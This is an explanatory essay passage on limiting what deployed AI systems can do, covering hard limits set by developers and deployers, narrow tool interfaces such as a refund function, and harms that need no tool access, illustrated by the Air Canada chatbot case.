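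*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI systems can do, argues for combining methods because each fails in its own way when used alone. It proposes hard limits, distinct from alignment, that would hold even when somebody tries to get around them. Developers could limit what goes into the training data or alter the trained model, and whoever runs the system could restrict its inputs, outputs and actions. The first two methods involve the model, so even someone who trusts hard limits more than good behaviour has a reason to care which model an agent uses.

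Deployers can limit what a model can do through a connection by making the interface smaller. A refund function that accepts only an order number and pays only the original card gives even a clever model very few options, provided the function itself has no flaws. This works much less well for general-purpose browser and computer tools, so deployers who choose those tools depend more on the model than deployers who choose narrow ones.

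### Harms that need no connection

Some harms require only text or images, so permission settings on a company's database would not prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor make two exceptions to their own argument: AI-generated sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and memorised copyrighted material. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself when the danger is people relying on wrong legal or medical advice. McDermid and colleagues cite bomb-making instructions as a typical concern of upstream safety.

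Most of these dangers are more relevant to developers than to a shop that wants help with refunds, but wrong advice affects deployers too. Air Canada had to pay compensation because its chatbot made a false statement, which required no access to any payment system. Even if the online shop removed all of its support agent's tools, the agent could still promise refunds the shop does not offer. To reduce those errors, the shop would need a more accurate model, better information for the model to read, or a person to check its answers.
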